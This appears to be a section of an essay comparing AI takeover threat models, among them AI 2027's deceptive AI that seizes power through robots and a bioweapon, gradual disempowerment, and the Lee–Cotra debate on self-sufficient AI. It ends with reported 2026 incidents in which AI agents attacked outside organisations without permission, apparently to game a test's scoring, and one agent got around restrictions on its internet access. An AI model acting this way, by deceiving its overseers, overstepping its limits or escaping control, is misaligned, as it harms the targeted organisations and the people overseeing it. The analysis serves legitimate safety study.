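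The options in Sotala's table allow 324 combinations, leaving aside how capable an AI must be before it turns on people. That number is a poor measure of the danger, because many of the combinations are close variants and some may be very unlikely. Suppose there are four routes to disaster, each with a 10 per cent chance. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 34 per cent. If all four fail whenever people monitor their AIs properly, that chance could be close to 10 per cent. Sotala shows convincingly that refuting the nanotechnology route does not remove the danger, but we cannot tell from a list of routes how much danger is left.

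### Power through robots in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, is closer to the scenario from 2001. An American company automates its own AI research and reaches superintelligence within about a year. In one of the two endings, the AI has goals of its own but appears loyal, so the government and the military come to rely on it. It directs the building of robots and factories on a huge scale, and kills the human population with a biological weapon once the robots no longer need people.

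The takeoff in *AI 2027* lasts months rather than hours, and ordinary factories and robots do the job of assemblers. People supply the land, the permits and the first workers. In a later interview, summarised in *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, Kokotajlo said they would do so because whoever first builds a robot economy run by superintelligence will have enormous economic and military advantages. He expected extinction by default, because the AI could pursue its goals better without people. He gave odds of roughly 25 to 30 per cent for a better future, with international agreements that countries could verify by checking one another's hardware.

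This version explains production more plausibly than the early one, because it depends only on kinds of machines that engineers already know how to build. But its assumption of secrecy is less plausible, because the AI must seem trustworthy to many institutions for years while they build the equipment that will make it independent. People could discover the deception at any point and still stop the AI.

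### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which people permanently lose control because companies, governments and cultural institutions stop needing them. The scenario assumes that AI improves in small steps and that no AI ever seizes power, and it doesn't depend on deception.

People influence these institutions deliberately by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think people have more influence, though less visibly, because institutions depend on them. A government needs taxpayers, and soldiers who might refuse an order. A company needs workers, whose wages also make them customers. About 60 per cent of American national income has gone to labour for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP. If AI does the work more cheaply, the money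 goes elsewhere, and institutions lose a strong reason to serve people. States that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent, since a government that doesn't depend on taxing its citizens can more easily ignore them.

The loss could be hard to notice. Suppose the economy grows tenfold while labour's share falls from 60 to 10 per cent. Workers as a group then earn about 67 per cent more than before but command a much smaller share of the economy, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. If labour's share falls to 3 per cent instead, workers earn half as much as before and may have to compete with AI companies for land and energy. In a simplified model of automation that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first and then collapse before machines have taken over every task, so rising wages would not mean that people were safe.

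Governments could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. But people would then rely on a state that no longer needed them. Companies and countries would also be under pressure to automate, since they might lose to more automated rivals if they kept people in charge.

Like the original argument about control, this one assumes that people can bargain with whoever needs them. In the 2001 version, the AI ends that need by building its own infrastructure, whereas here people end it themselves by replacing one another with machines. This doesn't require nanotechnology, but the machines must still do nearly all valuable work, including physical work. As long as robots are clumsy and expensive, builders, nurses and electricians will keep some of their economic power.

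In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that the scenario leaves out most of what people do when a technology threatens them. He points out that the feedback in the scenario only makes matters worse. The people in it hardly organise, protest or change direction, although the history of technology is full of conflict and reversals. He thinks the expectation of powerful AI could cause a social upheaval before the AI arrives.

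Jedlička is right that a smooth decline without serious opposition is unlikely, but the opposition could fail. Kulveit and colleagues consider that people might notice and resist, and they answer that the same economic pressures would weaken the governments and movements that people resisted through. Neither side can measure whether the resistance or the economic pressure would be stronger. Jedlička's criticism therefore makes this particular path less likely, but it doesn't show that people would keep control on other paths.

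The table compares each scenario with the five steps of the early argument.

| Scenario | AI improves itself | Very fast | In one place | New physical technology | People cannot correct it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's takeover in *Superintelligence* | Kept | Kept | Kept | One means among several | Kept |
| Sotala: gradual takeover | Not needed | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped | Kept, because society relies on the AIs |
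| Sotala: desperate AIs | Not needed | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped, since people contain them |
| Sotala: strategy adviser | Not needed | Dropped | Kept | Dropped | Kept |
| *AI 2027*, takeover ending | Kept | Kept, but over months | Mostly kept, with a Chinese rival close behind | Ordinary robots and a biological weapon instead | Kept |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Not needed | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped | Kept, because people lose their influence |

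### What AI still needs people for

Some critics think the early writers were right to give the AI in their scenarios its own means of production, and that later versions of the argument drop this too easily. Yamakawa (2024) distinguishes intellectual ability from the ability to sustain oneself in the physical world. An AI could far exceed people intellectually and still be unable to sustain itself physically.

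AI Impacts published a short version of this objection, in reply to Yudkowsky's picture of everyone on Earth falling dead in the same second. An AI that killed everyone would probably destroy itself too, because people run the power stations and replace the parts that break. The chips in data centres last about five to seven years, and making new ones requires specialised companies in many countries, whose engineers keep much of the necessary knowledge in their heads. The AI could try to learn all these skills beforehand, but it would have to practise them to be sure, and people would notice an AI running a chip factory much more easily than a hidden goal.

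A commenter replied that the post did not try to find solutions from the AI's point of view. The post's objection rules out a sudden massacre by an AI that cares about the long term and has no industry of its own. It is weaker against a patient AI, which could wait for people to build an automated industry for their own reasons.

The fullest version comes from Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has long covered robots and self-driving cars. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, he and Ajeya Cotra debated what Cotra calls self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems and machines that could keep running and multiplying if every human died. Cotra thought this more likely than not within ten years. Lee gave it less than a 10 per cent chance within twenty years. His median estimate was fifty years, and he saw a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it would never happen.

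Lee did not rest his case on any limit to AI's intelligence. He accepted that within ten years AI might have the mental abilities it needed. His doubts were about everything else:

- Current robots handle objects much less well than a human hand, which has many touch sensors and can apply exactly the right force.
- A robot that needs factory repairs after a week is of little use, while a human body can work for decades.
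- The last part of a job is often the hardest to automate. Companies may prefer a cheap machine that does 99 per cent of the work and a person who does the rest.
- These remaining jobs are scattered across the world, in mines, forests and crawl spaces, so a small group of people in one place could not do them.
- Much practical knowledge is unwritten. If everyone in the chip industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, Lee thought the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production.

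He also gave the example of Starship's delivery robots, which are little more than boxes on wheels. They already seemed to work well when he wrote about them six years earlier, and he expected to see them everywhere soon. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere.

Cotra answered that poor "brains" are the main thing holding robots back, and that AI companies are improving them quickly. Chip factories cannot meet demand, so companies have a strong reason to automate them and to train AI on what their workers know. A very capable AI could also learn by trial and error, as people do. She added that a superintelligence might skip ordinary robots and develop microscopic, partly biological machines. That path would again rely on nanotechnology and face the same difficulties as before.

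Whether Cotra's ten-year forecast is plausible depends on how many robots an AI population would need. She thought one of reasonable size would need millions of bodies, while Lee spoke of 100 million or a billion robots all over the world. Cotra believed manufacturers were making thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year. If they made 10,000 in the first year, doubled production every year and none broke down, there would be about 10 million after ten years, and the total would pass 100 million in the fourteenth year. Even with steady annual doubling, her forecast is therefore plausible only if millions are enough or if specialised machines do much of the work.

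### Whether dependence keeps people in control

Lee's argument is strong evidence that AI will need people for some time, but weaker evidence that people will stay in charge, because a ruler can depend on subjects without obeying them. In a January 2026 essay on self-sufficient AI, Cotra considered it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep robust control while still relying on people for key physical tasks.

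Lee himself agreed that an AI might one day be able to run a society in which people wore cameras and earpieces and carried out the AI's instructions. He thought this would be possible at least a decade before robots could replace everyone, though he hoped people would not put up with such a society.

Refusing to work for an AI is effective only if nobody else takes over the work. An AI that needed 40 million workers would have to recruit about one person in 200 worldwide. If it needed only a thousand, it would have to recruit one in eight million, and might manage that through bribery or threats. Cotra guessed that the AI systems of 2026 needed tens of millions of people. She wanted researchers to map the whole supply chain from mines to data centres and track how quickly the number of people needed falls.

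How quickly workers could stop an AI also depends on the work they do. Technicians can shut down a data centre at once by cutting the electricity, but halting chip production has a much slower effect. If an AI's chips last six years and their ages are evenly spread, half of them will still be working three years after the last new one arrives. Dependence on chip factories therefore leaves people time to respond, but does not let them stop the AI immediately.

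Much of this debate is about extinction, which is harder to cause than a loss of control. In 2025 the American research organisation RAND studied whether AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, a pandemic or deliberate overheating of the planet. The Sociable reports that RAND named four requirements for this, including the ability to survive without human maintainers. One of the researchers wrote in Scientific American that even a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand could eventually restore the species. RAND still judged a pandemic a plausible extinction threat.

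In the discussion under *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, one writer replied that an AI in control would have no reason to hurry. It could keep the people it needed alive and wait. Its physical dependence on them would protect their lives for a while, but it would not restore their say over the future.

### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents at two leading companies acted against outside organisations without permission. OpenAI reported that its agents probably attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, in July. According to METR, about 700 of some 1,200 agents in a security test took part in the attack, and they seemed mainly focused on how the test was scored. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, some of them as early as April.

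Both companies then paused some of their work. OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks in the summer, and in September announced a broader pause for its most capable models after another agent got around restrictions on its internet access. Anthropic stopped some security tests and suspended its riskier training for several weeks.

These cases are good evidence that AI systems far below superintelligence can take harmful actions that nobody authorised, and that many agents can take part in the same attack. Both happened on existing computers and networks, so they support Sotala's point that an AI can be dangerous without new physical technology.

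They are not evidence of a takeoff, because the agents did not rapidly become more capable by redesigning themselves. METR's finding about the test also suggests that the agents were pursuing a narrow aim rather than trying to become independent of people.

People did not lose control permanently. Investigators traced the attacks, and the companies could stop the agents, which still ran on computers that people operated. But the companies found out only afterwards. OpenAI linked one attack to its own agents about a week after it ended, by which time Hugging Face had already disclosed it, and Anthropic took up to several months to disclose its earliest case. OpenAI could still stop its agents after a week, but the same delay could matter much more if an AI used it to copy itself to computers its developers could not reach.
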